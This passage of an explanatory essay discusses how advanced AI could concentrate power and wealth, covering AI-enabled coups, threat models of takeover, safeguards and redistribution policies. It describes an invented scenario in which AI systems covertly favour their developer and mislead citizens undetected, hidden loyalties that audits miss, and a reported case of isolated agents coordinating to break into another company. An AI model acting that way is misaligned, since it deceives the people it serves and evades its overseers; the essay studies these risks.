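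Officials are best placed to use the first route and controllers the other two, while ordinary investors can't use any of them. Hadshar acknowledges that mature democracies almost never have coups, which is some reassurance, but that record comes from a time when every coup needed human supporters. Several successful coups needed only a few battalions, because the plotters persuaded other forces to stay out of the way.

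### How checks on power could erode

A group could also gain control without a coup, if the institutions that limit its power stopped working. Chan and colleagues argue that checks between states, companies and branches of government work only while nobody can vastly outthink and outmanoeuvre the rest.

An intelligence explosion could turn a state's modest lead in military research into a decisive one, for example in cyberspace. Rivals who saw this coming might threaten to attack first, or do so. A company could also gain influence over a government in secret. People with private access to a frontier system could use it to work out how to persuade particular ministers or regulators, who would not know what kind of system was being used to influence them.

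Within a government, automation could weaken the courts and the legislature. Today, if a judge rules that a surveillance programme is illegal, the president's lawyers and the programme's staff know they could be prosecuted for continuing it. The threat of prosecution would not deter an AI system that answered only to the president.

Carvalho describes how companies and states might merge into a single power. In this scenario, governments that need growth and fear foreign rivals give AI companies their own, looser laws. The companies use this advantage to buy much of the economy, including energy and transport, and security concerns then bring them into the state. They could also punish a country or a firm by cutting off its AI, much as a national strike cuts off labour.

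Hadshar illustrates the slow version with an invented story set between 2029 and 2035. In 2029, a company called Apex AI builds systems that do AI research as well as people can. Its rivals, some of them in China, are only months behind, so the American government puts all the country's AI development under a secret Oversight Council. Apex gets three of the nine seats and supplies the council's security, data analysis and AI advisers.

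By 2032, AI companies generate most federal tax revenue, and the council directs hundreds of millions of AI workers. The president wants to block a merger between Apex and a rival, Paradox AI, because together they would control 60% of the computing power behind American AI. The council's economic models predict a collapse if he blocks it, so he drops the idea. The systems are subtly favouring Apex, but weaker models can't detect the bias. When citizens ask their own AI advisers about the merger, the advisers defend it, since most of them are older products of the same two companies.

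In one scenario, the American economy triples by 2035 while other countries stagnate. Executives at Apex and Paradox could seize power openly, but they don't need to, because their AI systems already shape every major decision.

Nobody in the story sends in troops, and Apex's shareholders presumably become very rich without gaining any say. The story's weakest point is that the bias stays hidden for years, because Paradox, before the merger, and the Chinese laboratories would have had a motive to expose it and systems nearly as good as Apex's. If the economy tripled in the six years after 2029, it grew by about 20% a year, which is far faster than most economists expect.

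### What a four-month lead is worth

In the story, rivals start only months behind. At the tenfold pace in Chan and colleagues' projection, a four-month lead equals forty months of progress at today's pace.

That calculation assumes that the follower is still moving at the old pace during those four months. The result is quite different if it speeds up too:

| When the follower also reaches a tenfold pace | Gap after 4 months | Gap after a year |
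|---|---:|---:|
| At the same time as the leader | 4 months' progress | 4 months' progress |
| Four months later | 40 months' progress | 40 months' progress |
| Never | 40 months' progress | 112 months' progress |

A follower that starts four months behind and speeds up at the same time as the leader falls no further behind, and the gap is only 12 days of work at the new pace. If it speeds up four months later, the gap grows until then and doesn't close afterward. The follower is still only four months behind by the calendar, but the leader has four months in which it is vastly more capable.

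Davidson and Houlden give some idea of how likely such a gap is. In their model of a software intelligence explosion, there is about a 40% chance that three or more years of AI progress would fit into four months or less, and about a 10% chance that ten or more years would. These figures depend on the same uncertain estimates of research returns as other models of an explosion.

A leader's relative advantage can also grow when its rival follows the same path a fixed time behind. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* notes that this happens whenever growth is faster than exponential. Suppose capability is on course to become infinite on a certain date, and doubles each time the number of months left halves. A leader with 24 months left is only 17% more capable than a follower with 28. Twenty months later they have 4 and 8 months left, and the leader is twice as capable. After three more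 months it is five times as capable, although the follower is still four months behind. Real progress would flatten at some point and the follower would then catch up, so the leader would have to use its advantage before that happened.

It might buy up rare minerals and sites for power stations before others realised their value, or file huge numbers of patents. It might also try to outgrow everyone else. According to Hadshar, no country now earns more than a quarter of world income, and no company earns as much as 1%. If a company did earn 1%, and its income doubled every year while everyone else's grew by 3%, it would pass half of world income after seven years and 99% after fourteen. It would have to keep rivals from catching up for most of that time, so a four-month lead would be far too short unless it led to a more lasting advantage.

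The research organisation RAND calls a durable lead a decisive economic advantage. It arises when AI capability, the use of AI across the economy and reinvestment strengthen one another, so that the gap keeps widening. *Decisive Economic Advantage*, the author's summary of the underlying model, argues that a follower could match the leader's AI and still fall behind because it would have fewer data centres and fewer businesses using AI. A follower with equally good software but a tenth of the chips could run only a tenth as many AI workers.

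### Reasons power might stay spread out

Several laboratories are close to the frontier. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have repeatedly overtaken one another, and none has held a long lead. Open models, which anyone can download and run, lag the best closed models by about four months, according to a May 2026 analysis by Edwards and Emberson that Chan and colleagues cite. If several companies reached full automation of AI research within a few weeks of one another, no single group would have much time to exploit its lead.

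Comparisons like these mostly cover released models. A company that kept its best system to itself could be further ahead than outsiders knew, so a short lag between public models would be weaker evidence that rivals are close during an intelligence explosion than it is now.

Knowledge also leaks when researchers change employers or publish papers, and when rivals train their models on the answers of better ones. Thieves may also copy a model. Secrecy and automation would close some of these channels, because a company with few human researchers has few who can leave, and outsiders can't train on the answers of a model they can't use. A follower that stole the leader's model could still gain its whole software advantage overnight, but not its hardware.

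Better AI also helps defenders. A bank can use it to find and repair flaws in its software before criminals exploit them, and Chan and colleagues think attack and defence could keep pace in largely digital fields. They also think progress could make the world more stable where defence has the advantage. Vaccines are harder because people have to make and deliver each dose, while a virus spreads by itself. Even in digital fields, defenders keep up only if their systems are about as good as the attackers'.

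Competition between laboratories would protect some people more than others. Carvalho says that his argument about market power depends on how easily rivals can catch up, but that his argument about social reforms does not. If machines did the work and the fighting, he argues, elites would have a reason to undo reforms such as public education, however many AI companies there were. If five rival groups controlled AI, they would limit one another's power, and an heiress could move her money to whichever group treated her best, but a nurse with no savings would have little to offer any of them.

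A small group would also need to trust its AI systems. A comment on the forum version of *AI-enabled coups* argues that anyone attempting such a coup would make it easy for misaligned systems to take power for themselves, because the plotters would have too few people to supervise them. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work in isolation coordinated through a makeshift message board and broke into the AI company Hugging Face. That kind of behavior would worry a careful plotter, and Hadshar lists fear of misalignment among the reasons power might stay distributed. But that fear weakens as alignment improves, and a reckless plotter might ignore the danger.

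*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* cautions that concentrated power isn't by itself evidence of permanent disempowerment. Anyone who predicts permanent disempowerment has to explain why the usual ways of correcting abuses would fail. Hadshar offers three reasons. Strikes and uprisings would have little force if machines did the work and the policing. An AI-run government could preserve a dictator's aims after his death. A regime that ruled the whole world would have no foreign enemies. The first reason applies as soon as automation is nearly complete, but the other two require much more. A dictator's heirs might change the machines' instructions, and worldwide rule would be hard to achieve.

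Spreading powerful AI widely is also dangerous, because some users might build biological weapons. A single developer would have no competitors, so it could be more careful. Hadshar accepts both points, but replies that the contest to become that developer would encourage people to take reckless risks.

### Safeguards, and how binding they are

Most proposed safeguards are meant to restore outsiders' ability to notice an attempt to take control or refuse to take part in it. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments could place independent auditors inside AI companies, as American regulators already do at nuclear power stations and large banks. Auditors could check who has access to unreleased systems and look for signs of tampering. They would help less if a system had a hidden loyalty that the best available tests couldn't detect.

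Others want to share access to the strongest systems with bodies that oversee the powerful. Hadshar proposes giving trusted parties such as Congress and auditors access when public release would be unsafe. Chan and colleagues want governments to buy AI tools that strengthen checks between branches of government, and citizens to have timely access to systems that help them expose unlawful uses of AI. If AI progress sped up tenfold, a legislature that received each system four months late would be questioning officials whose systems were ahead by forty months of progress at the old pace.

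Safeguards against one group can strengthen another. If officials supervised AI companies more closely, a laboratory head would find it harder to seize power, but the officials might find it easier. Chan and colleagues warn that a badly drafted law could let a government slow research at every company except its favourite. Hadshar suggests writing contracts between laboratories and governments so that neither side gains too much influence, and building data centres in several democracies.

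By late 2026, lawmakers had mainly adopted disclosure rules. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, from September 2025, requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents, and it protects whistleblowers. The law is binding, but its maximum fine of $1 million per violation is trivial for a company worth hundreds of billions. New York's RAISE Act, passed in December 2025, takes effect in January 2027. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, though companies can sign it to help show that they comply with binding European law.

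None of these rules gives a court or legislature its own access to a company's best system. As Chan and colleagues complain, such rules also reveal too little about AI use inside laboratories. Most other commitments in the United States are promises that companies can withdraw.

AI that refuses unlawful orders is further along in practice, but it depends on the companies' own rules. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, instructs them not to help concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic itself asks, and compares this to a soldier refusing to fire on peaceful protesters. But Anthropic can rewrite the constitution at any time, and according to *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* (2026), the constitution doesn't apply to the models the company supplies to the US Department of Defense. Anthropic did insist that the military not use its technology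 for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that fire without a human decision. The paper credits Anthropic with resisting a government more forcefully than any other major AI company has, but concludes that neither the constitution nor the contract was enough.

Refusal matters most in armed forces, where commanders also have the strongest reasons not to want it. In 1962, the Soviet naval officer Vasily Arkhipov talked his submarine's captain out of launching a nuclear torpedo at American ships. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) asks whether AI systems in charge of dangerous weapons could leave room for that kind of disobedience. It suggests that each country insist that its adversaries keep people in control of their forces. Even a government that disliked disobedience in its own army would be safer if its rival's officers could refuse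 orders, so each side would have something to offer in a negotiation.

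## The case that most people gain

Automation could make people better off even if it lowered their pay, because it would also lower prices. Suppose a nurse spends $30,000 a year on things that machines could learn to provide, such as food, clothes, repairs and legal advice, and another $20,000 on rent. If the first group became 90% cheaper, she could live as she does now for $23,000 a year. Competition between sellers could lower prices this much without any tax on the machines' owners.

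### What abundance could bring

In Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition*, the technology analyst Ben Thompson extends this reasoning to the case where AI can do every job. It could then do those jobs for everybody, so people could have all the food, clothing and services they want. He asks whether it would matter who owned the robots. His precedent is farming, which employed 81% of Americans in 1810 and about 1% two centuries later. Food became plentiful and far cheaper, and people moved into kinds of work that nobody had imagined.

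*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* also lists among the possible gains medical advances that could greatly lengthen healthy life, and tools that could help people cooperate and govern themselves better. Medical knowledge is unusually easy to share, since a cure that works for one patient can work for millions. Expert help could spread too. A billionaire's private doctor has time for only a few patients, but an AI doctor could advise anyone with a phone. This is the most persuasive part of the hopeful view, because the rich would lose nothing if everyone else had the same cures and advice.

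But a product can be expensive even when it costs little to make. In 2000, a year of HIV treatment cost more than $10,000 per patient. In 2001, the Indian company Cipla offered a combination of the drugs for $350 a year. The lower price came from a new seller that didn't charge the patent holders' prices, not from a thirtyfold drop in production costs. If a few AI companies held the patents on new cures, they could charge high prices too.

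The nurse's budget also depends on her rent not rising and on her having an income. If her rent doubled, her present way of life would cost $43,000, and her landlord would take most of the gain. If she had no income, she couldn't pay even $23,000. Even in Thompson's world, where everyone can have everything, people would still need money or somebody willing to pay for them.

Atkinson (2026), in *No, AI Will Not Skyrocket Income Inequality*, argues that fears of exploding inequality rest on far-fetched assumptions about monopolies, mass job loss and winner-take-all markets. This is a reasonable objection to forecasts for the next few years, but it is weaker against forecasts about full automation.

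### A smaller gap in ability

AI could also reduce inequality between workers. The economist Glenn Loury (2026) compares it to eyeglasses, which stopped poor sight from being a lifelong handicap, even though they didn't give everyone perfect sight. A nurse practitioner with a diagnostic tool might come close to a specialist's judgement in some cases, and a small-business owner could do work that used to take several professionals.

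Early experiments support the comparison. Social Europe's *AI Lets Novices Catch Up While the Biggest Gains Flow to Capital* describes a study of more than 5,000 customer-support agents whose employer gave them an AI assistant. Productivity rose 15% overall, but about 30% among the less skilled and less experienced. With the assistant, agents two months into the job did about as well as unassisted agents with more than six months' experience. In another experiment, in which nearly 1,200 adults worked on a business problem, access to AI removed about three quarters of the gap between people with more and less education.

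Gardels reports in *How The 'AI Job Shock' Will Differ From The 'China Trade Shock'* that the labour economist David Autor is hopeful about the middle class. Autor expects nurses, designers and production managers to become more valuable once they can use knowledge that only doctors or specialists had before.

These experiments measure performance, and Lichtinger, in *AI Narrows Performance Gaps*, questions whether narrower performance gaps mean less inequality. An employer whose beginners work as well as veterans might pay the beginners more, but might also pay the veterans less or hire fewer people. Loury himself expects AI to widen inequality at first, because top lawyers and programmers will get more out of it than others and families with money are better placed to teach their children to judge when to trust a machine.

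The eyeglasses comparison also assumes that people still have a job to do. Glasses help a short-sighted watchmaker because customers still need a watchmaker. If AI made watches on its own, the gap between good and bad watchmakers would close because neither would be needed. Even before then, Social Europe warns, the few companies that own the leading models could charge fees across the whole economy, so pay could become more equal among workers while owners moved further ahead of them all.

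### Comfort, rank, security and voice

People can gain in comfort while losing in other ways. Someone who lives in a beautiful flat but can be evicted at a day's notice has comfort without security. A pensioner in a rich dictatorship may have both but no political voice. Growth also can't raise everyone's rank, because rank depends on what other people have.

Thompson thinks the fear of inequality is mostly about rank. When he first flew, at about ten, it filled him with wonder and gave him some status among his friends in small-town Wisconsin. Now anyone can open Instagram, see strangers on private jets and feel poorer, despite having technology that the richest person alive fifty years ago could not have bought. He concludes that Trammell and Patel are worried about envy, and that envy is a poor reason for "authoritarian capital controls".

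This is a fair reply to people who object to great fortunes as such, but it leaves out security and political voice. Imas told Patel that people can now earn income from their labour, whoever governs them. If they lived on a government cheque instead, they would depend on elected officials for basic needs, which he called a really dangerous arrangement. The economist Joseph Stiglitz fears that AI will worsen political as well as economic inequality (Gioino, 2026, *Nobel laureate Joe Stiglitz says not only can AI take your job*). If he is right, a large enough difference in rank could lead people to lose their political voice, and later perhaps their comfort.

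### How far a small gift would go

A very rich world could end material poverty even if the rich were not very generous. Suppose American billionaires gave 1% of their wealth to people abroad. To provide the equivalent of $500,000 for each of the world's 8.2 billion people, that 1% would have to be about $4,100 trillion, so the billionaires would need $410,000 trillion in total. They had about $6 trillion in 2024, so their wealth would have to grow roughly 70,000-fold, or 16 doublings.

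| Gift to each person | Share of wealth given | Doublings needed | Time if wealth doubles every year | Time if it doubles every 20 years |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| $500,000 | 1% | 16 | 16 years | 320 years |
| $500,000 | 10% | 13 | 13 years | 260 years |
| $5,000 | 1% | 9.5 | 9.5 years | 190 years |

The growth rate matters much more than generosity. If billionaires gave ten times as large a share, the date would come only three doublings sooner. At a doubling every 20 years, which is about 3.5% a year, nobody alive today would live to receive the $500,000. At a doubling every year, a newborn would receive it before leaving school, but a worker who lost her job in the second year would have a long wait.

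The calculation assumes that wealth is measured by what it buys for people. If shares in robot makers rose 70,000-fold while land and housing also became much more expensive, $500,000 would buy far less than it does now. In total, the gift is about 35 times what the whole world now produces in a year. If everyone tried to spend it at once, prices would rise sharply unless production had also grown enormously.

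The assumptions about giving are no safer. The donors would need to still control their wealth, choose foreigners over relatives, universities and causes at home, and send the money abroad despite governments that might want to tax it or keep it. Their giving could end poverty, but the result would be extremely unequal and could leave nearly everyone without influence. If there were still about 900 American billionaires, each would keep about $450 trillion on average, or 900 million times as much as each recipient.

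### Ways of sharing the gains

Trammell told Patel that people should separate how a government raises money from how it hands the money out. A tax on shopping could pay for cheques, for example, or for shares in AI companies. The main proposals differ in whose consent they need and in what happens when owners can move their capital elsewhere:

| Way of sharing | Who has to agree | If capital can move abroad | Countries without AI firms |
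|---|---|---|---|
| Tax on capital | Legislators, and in practice other governments | Owners move profits and data centres to low-tax countries | Collect little unless a treaty gives them part of the revenue |
| Tax on consumption | Legislators and voters, who will see higher prices | Still covers purchases at home, but not what the rich spend elsewhere | Can tax residents' use of foreign AI, if residents can afford any |
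| Tax on land and minerals | Legislators, against landowners' opposition | The land stays, though it may lose value | Can tax their own deposits, including foreign-owned ones |
| Cash payments | Every new government, for as long as payments last | Shrink if the taxes behind them shrink | Need their own revenue or foreign aid |
| Public or individual stakes in firms | Legislators who fund the purchase, then courts that protect the shares | Shareholders keep their claim wherever the firm goes | Can buy foreign shares, if the host country respects them |
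| Voluntary giving | The donors | Continues if the donors wish | Receive whatever donors choose to send |

In *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, Korinek and Lockwood (2026) argue for starting with consumption taxes. Governments now rely heavily on taxing wages, but if labour's share of national income fell to 5%, even a 100% tax on wages would raise only 5% of national income. A tax on spending reaches income from every source. A 25% tax on all purchases makes every dollar buy a fifth less, whether its owner earned it or inherited it. Korinek and Lockwood show that this has the same effect as a 20% tax on wages combined with a one-off 20% levy on existing wealth. Unlike a yearly tax on the returns to capital, a consumption tax doesn't discourage people from saving and investing.

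A tax on purchases, combined with equal payments to everyone, redistributes income towards the poor, even though they spend most of what they have. If the average person buys $60,000 of goods a year, a 25% tax pays for a $15,000 cheque for each person. A nurse who buys $40,000 of goods pays $10,000 in tax and comes out $5,000 ahead, while an heiress who buys $1 million of goods pays $250,000.

*Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) applies the idea to AI by proposing research into taxes on the tokens that models produce. Korinek and Lockwood would tax tokens only when the final customer uses them, because a bakery that paid tax on the AI that kept its accounts might go back to a worse method to avoid the tax. For similar reasons, they would leave taxes on robots and computing hardware for later.

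In a passage that Stratechery quotes, Trammell and Patel call a global and highly progressive tax on capital essentially the only way to prevent extreme inequality, unless the rich become unprecedentedly philanthropic. They differ from supporters of a consumption tax partly over what a tax is for. A consumption tax can pay for everyone's groceries, but a billionaire who reinvests all his income pays nothing until he spends it, so he can go on gathering companies and influence. A capital tax would slow him down, but only if he couldn't move his wealth out of its reach. More than 130 countries agreed in 2021 on a minimum tax of 15% on the profits of large multinationals, but in 2025 the G7 countries agreed to exempt American companies from its main provisions. A global tax on AI wealth would matter most in the United States, which is home to most of the leading AI companies, but it would also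 be hardest to apply there.

Korinek and Lockwood also end up favoring a tax on capital in their second stage, when AI systems, or a few owners who already have all they want, reinvest nearly everything, so a consumption tax would raise too little. They compare the problem to harvesting a growing tree, since taking too much now leaves less to take later. In their simplest case, the best yearly tax on AI capital equals the rate at which people discount the future, about 4%. If AI capital could grow by 20% a year and people were less willing to wait for that growth, the best rate would be about 11%. These figures assume a single economy in which the government can still make the machines' owner pay. If an AI system owned all the capital and made all the investment decisions, the government might find it harder to collect the tax than to choose the rate.

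Owners can't move land to another country, and taxing it doesn't reduce the supply. Korinek and Lockwood extend the argument to other things in fixed supply, such as radio spectrum, satellite orbits and unique datasets. Imas doubts that a land tax would raise enough, because being near other people would add less to the value of land in an economy of machines. But if solar panels and factories competed with farms for space, a land tax would raise more just when the poor most needed help paying for food.

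Imas prefers universal basic capital, a grant of shares to every citizen, to cash payments. He sees it as protection against a hostile government, because a shareholder's legal claim doesn't need renewing after each election. Korinek and Lockwood add that shares work like insurance, because they pay little if AI falls short of expectations and a great deal if it transforms the economy. Choosing the shares is difficult, and Patel asked what would happen if Anthropic became worthless and some unknown robotics company took over the economy. Trammell would raise money through a broad tax and buy shares with it, rather than confiscate well-known companies. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a more direct proposal by Bearer-Friend and Polcz, under which generative AI firms would pay a tax in shares.

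Citizens may also sell what they receive. In 1992, Russia gave its people vouchers for shares in state companies, and many sold them cheaply to buyers who built up large holdings. A government could prevent this by keeping the shares in a public fund and paying out only the dividends, but then people would again depend on whoever ran the fund.

Voluntary schemes require the fewest parties to agree. Under a windfall clause, an AI company promises in advance to share any exceptionally large profits. The company gives up little by promising this while the profits are hypothetical, but the people who control it would have the strongest reason to escape the promise once the profits were real.

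### Countries without AI firms

About 6.8 billion people live in low- and middle-income countries, and *What will AI do to global inequality* finds that development institutions disagree about their prospects. The World Bank calls AI "a lifeline" that these countries should grasp, while the United Nations Development Programme fears a new era of rising inequality between countries. Both could be right, since a farmer could get good medical advice from her phone while her cousin loses his call-centre job. Social Europe says cheap machine expertise puts service exports at risk in countries including India and the Philippines.

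A country can tax an AI company's profits only if it has some claim on them, so poor countries would gain little from taxes that rich countries kept for themselves. Trammell advises buying a claim now, through a sovereign wealth fund or subsidies for citizens who invest abroad. High returns would make even small savings useful. At 30% a year, $100 grows to about $1,380 in ten years, compared with $163 at 5%. He thinks it would take bad luck for machines to become productive enough to replace workers without also producing high returns or very cheap goods. But the risk is greater in countries that start with few savings, and little of what they have is invested in the world's leading companies.

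Owning foreign shares also means relying on a foreign government. In 2022, Western governments froze about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves after Russia invaded Ukraine. Although the freeze was a response to a war, it shows that a state can block another country's assets when it chooses to. A Nigerian saver with shares in an American AI company would have a worse version of the heiress's problem, because the saver couldn't vote for the government that enforced her claim.

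The alternative is for poor countries to use AI themselves. Imas points out that mobile banking is much more common in Nigeria than in Germany, and hopes that poor countries might skip a stage of development with AI too. If free models stayed only months behind the best ones, this could happen without charity. Trammell would put investment first because AI may arrive quickly, but would also pay for training in case it doesn't.

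### The intelligence curse

Compulsory sharing only works if the government wants it. The Intelligence Curse, by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, argues that AI could remove governments' reasons for wanting it. Modern states grow rich and strong because healthy, educated and fairly free citizens pay taxes, staff the army and invent things. A ruler who neglects them loses revenue and may lose power. If machines supplied the revenue and did the fighting, spending on schools and clinics would bring the government no return.

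Drago and Laine take the name from the resource curse. Countries rich in oil or minerals tend to have worse institutions, because a government funded by oil can ignore its people. In Equatorial Guinea, oil wealth raised average income to among the highest in Africa, but most people stayed poor.

They cite older examples of technology changing who held power. Bronze weapons were effective but scarce, so a small elite of charioteers could dominate a battlefield. Iron was much more common, and once smiths could work it, states could arm large numbers of ordinary men. Power spread more widely, and inequality fell. They think AI could concentrate power as bronze did.

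A kind government might not be able to resist the change either. If one country spent its machines' output on its people and a rival spent everything on more machines, the rival would grow faster and might come to dominate. The first country would then have to spend less on its people or risk being dominated. This pressure would be weakest for a country with a large lead, or for one whose rivals had agreed to limits.

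Drago and Laine doubt that abundance solves the problem, because greed and rivalry have no natural limit and people without power can't be sure of keeping what they have been given. They propose building technology that keeps people economically useful and able to challenge those in power. This would work only as long as such technology could compete with machines working alone.

### Norway, the Gulf and the pensioners

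Norway found large oil deposits in 1969 and shared the proceeds. Its public fund now holds about $2 trillion, or about $350,000 per Norwegian, and the government aims to spend about 3% of it a year. This shows that a government can earn a huge income from natural resources without abandoning its citizens. But Norway had free elections, a working civil service and honest courts long before it had oil, and it still needs Norwegians to work and pay taxes. Its example is good evidence for setting up institutions early, but it doesn't show what a state would do if it had no use for its people's work.

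The small Gulf monarchies are a closer comparison. Citizens make up only about a tenth of the population in Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, and foreigners do most of the work. The rulers need far less help from their citizens than most governments do, yet they give them health care, education and well-paid state jobs, though not the power to choose the government. Kuwait's citizens did elect an influential parliament until 2024, when the emir dissolved it and suspended parts of the constitution, but their benefits continued. The Gulf therefore supports both the hope that people would live comfortably and the fear that they would lose their say in government. Its foreign workers are useful but lack citizenship, and their experience shows that being useful isn't enough to secure good treatment.

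Scholars also dispute how strong the resource curse is. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) followed countries over long periods and found that growing dependence on oil and minerals did not generally make them more authoritarian. Many oil states were badly governed before they found oil. If bad institutions cause most of the harm, countries with good institutions have less to fear from AI than the analogy suggests.

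Retired people in democracies show that a group can win a share of national income with votes alone. Most no longer work, but politicians court them because they vote in large numbers. In most years since 2011, British governments have raised the state pension by the highest of inflation, wage growth and 2.5%. Full automation might make this easier, because nearly everyone would be in the pensioners' position and few workers would be left to resent the cost.

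But pensioners are a minority in societies that still depend on workers. A government that cancelled elections to save money on pensions would face opposition from the pensioners' children, who drive the trains and serve in the army. Pensioners' votes count because elections bind the government, and the government's need for millions of workers and soldiers helps keep elections binding. The example is strong evidence that citizens can stay comfortable without working while democracy survives, but weak evidence that democracy would survive if the government didn't need their children's work either.

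### The inequality AI starts from

Norway was fortunate to be fairly equal already when it found oil. Krugman (2026), in *AI in an Age of Oligarchy*, similarly thinks the United States would probably have contained the damage from AI if it had arrived in the 1950s or 1960s, when taxes were strongly progressive and regulators enforced competition law. But AI is arriving when wealth is more concentrated than in the Gilded Age of the late nineteenth century and a handful of billionaires have great political influence. The people who would pay new taxes on AI wealth are well placed to stop them. Krugman leaves open the possibility that AI will provoke a reaction against the oligarchy.

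The present elite also differs from older ones. Internazionale's *La classe dominante ai tempi dell'intelligenza artificiale* (2026), an Italian version of an essay from the American magazine Noema, starts with the political writer James Burnham's 1941 prediction that managers would replace capitalists. Instead, the managers became capitalists themselves. The economist Branko Milanović calls the result homoploutia, in which the same people are in the top tenth for both pay and income from capital. A surgeon or a banker can now turn a high salary into a fortune in shares.

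In *The End Of Upward Mobility* (Noema, 2026), Milanović and Nils Gilman expect AI to undermine today's meritocracy. If machines replaced highly paid professionals, those who already owned capital would lose their salaries but keep their investments, while their younger colleagues would lose their salaries before they had invested anything. The elite would then become more like an aristocracy, with membership by inheritance. This could also give redistribution new allies, since politicians find it harder to ignore lawyers and doctors who fear for their children's prospects than call-centre workers.

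### Slowing down to gain time

Most of these remedies take years to set up, because sovereign funds have to grow and governments have to negotiate tax treaties. In September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI companies admit outside evaluators, coordinate on the speed of progress and support international cooperation. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that the industry needed to pace itself. If AI progressed at three times today's pace instead of ten, a legislature that took three years to pass a tax would have to catch up with nine years' worth of change instead of thirty.

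Mark Zuckerberg suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, and President Trump promised never to "stifle" AI. The main practical objection to slowing down is that others might not. If a leader was ahead by forty months of progress at today's pace, and it slowed to three times that pace while a follower moved at ten times, the follower would catch up in less than six months. An agreement among companies to go slower could also protect the leaders from competition, which is a reason to involve governments and independent inspectors.

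About 60 million people die each year, so if AI-driven medicine could prevent one death in ten, each year of delay would also lead to 6 million preventable deaths. The number would be lower if the limits applied only to building more powerful systems and let hospitals and laboratories keep using the ones they had.

A slower transition might also be worse for redistribution. Patel wondered whether a fast take-off would make sharing easier, because there would be more wealth to share. Imas agreed that gradual job losses could be one of the worst cases politically. Governments spent heavily and fast in the pandemic because everyone could see the emergency. Telephone operators were replaced too slowly to cause one, though most of them ended up in work that paid less. Trammell thinks the period in which AI displaces many people without creating much wealth would probably be short. Extra time is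 most useful for building up public or individual ownership, which can't be done in a panic, while governments find it easier to send out cheques in an emergency.

Trammell also sees an advantage in having one company well ahead, because it could slow down for safety without losing its lead. If it were a public company with widely held shares, its profits needn't go to only a few people. Patel worries that such a company would be an easy target for a government that wanted to control it. If a government did take control, the shareholders' claims might not protect them any better than the nurse's cheque protected her.
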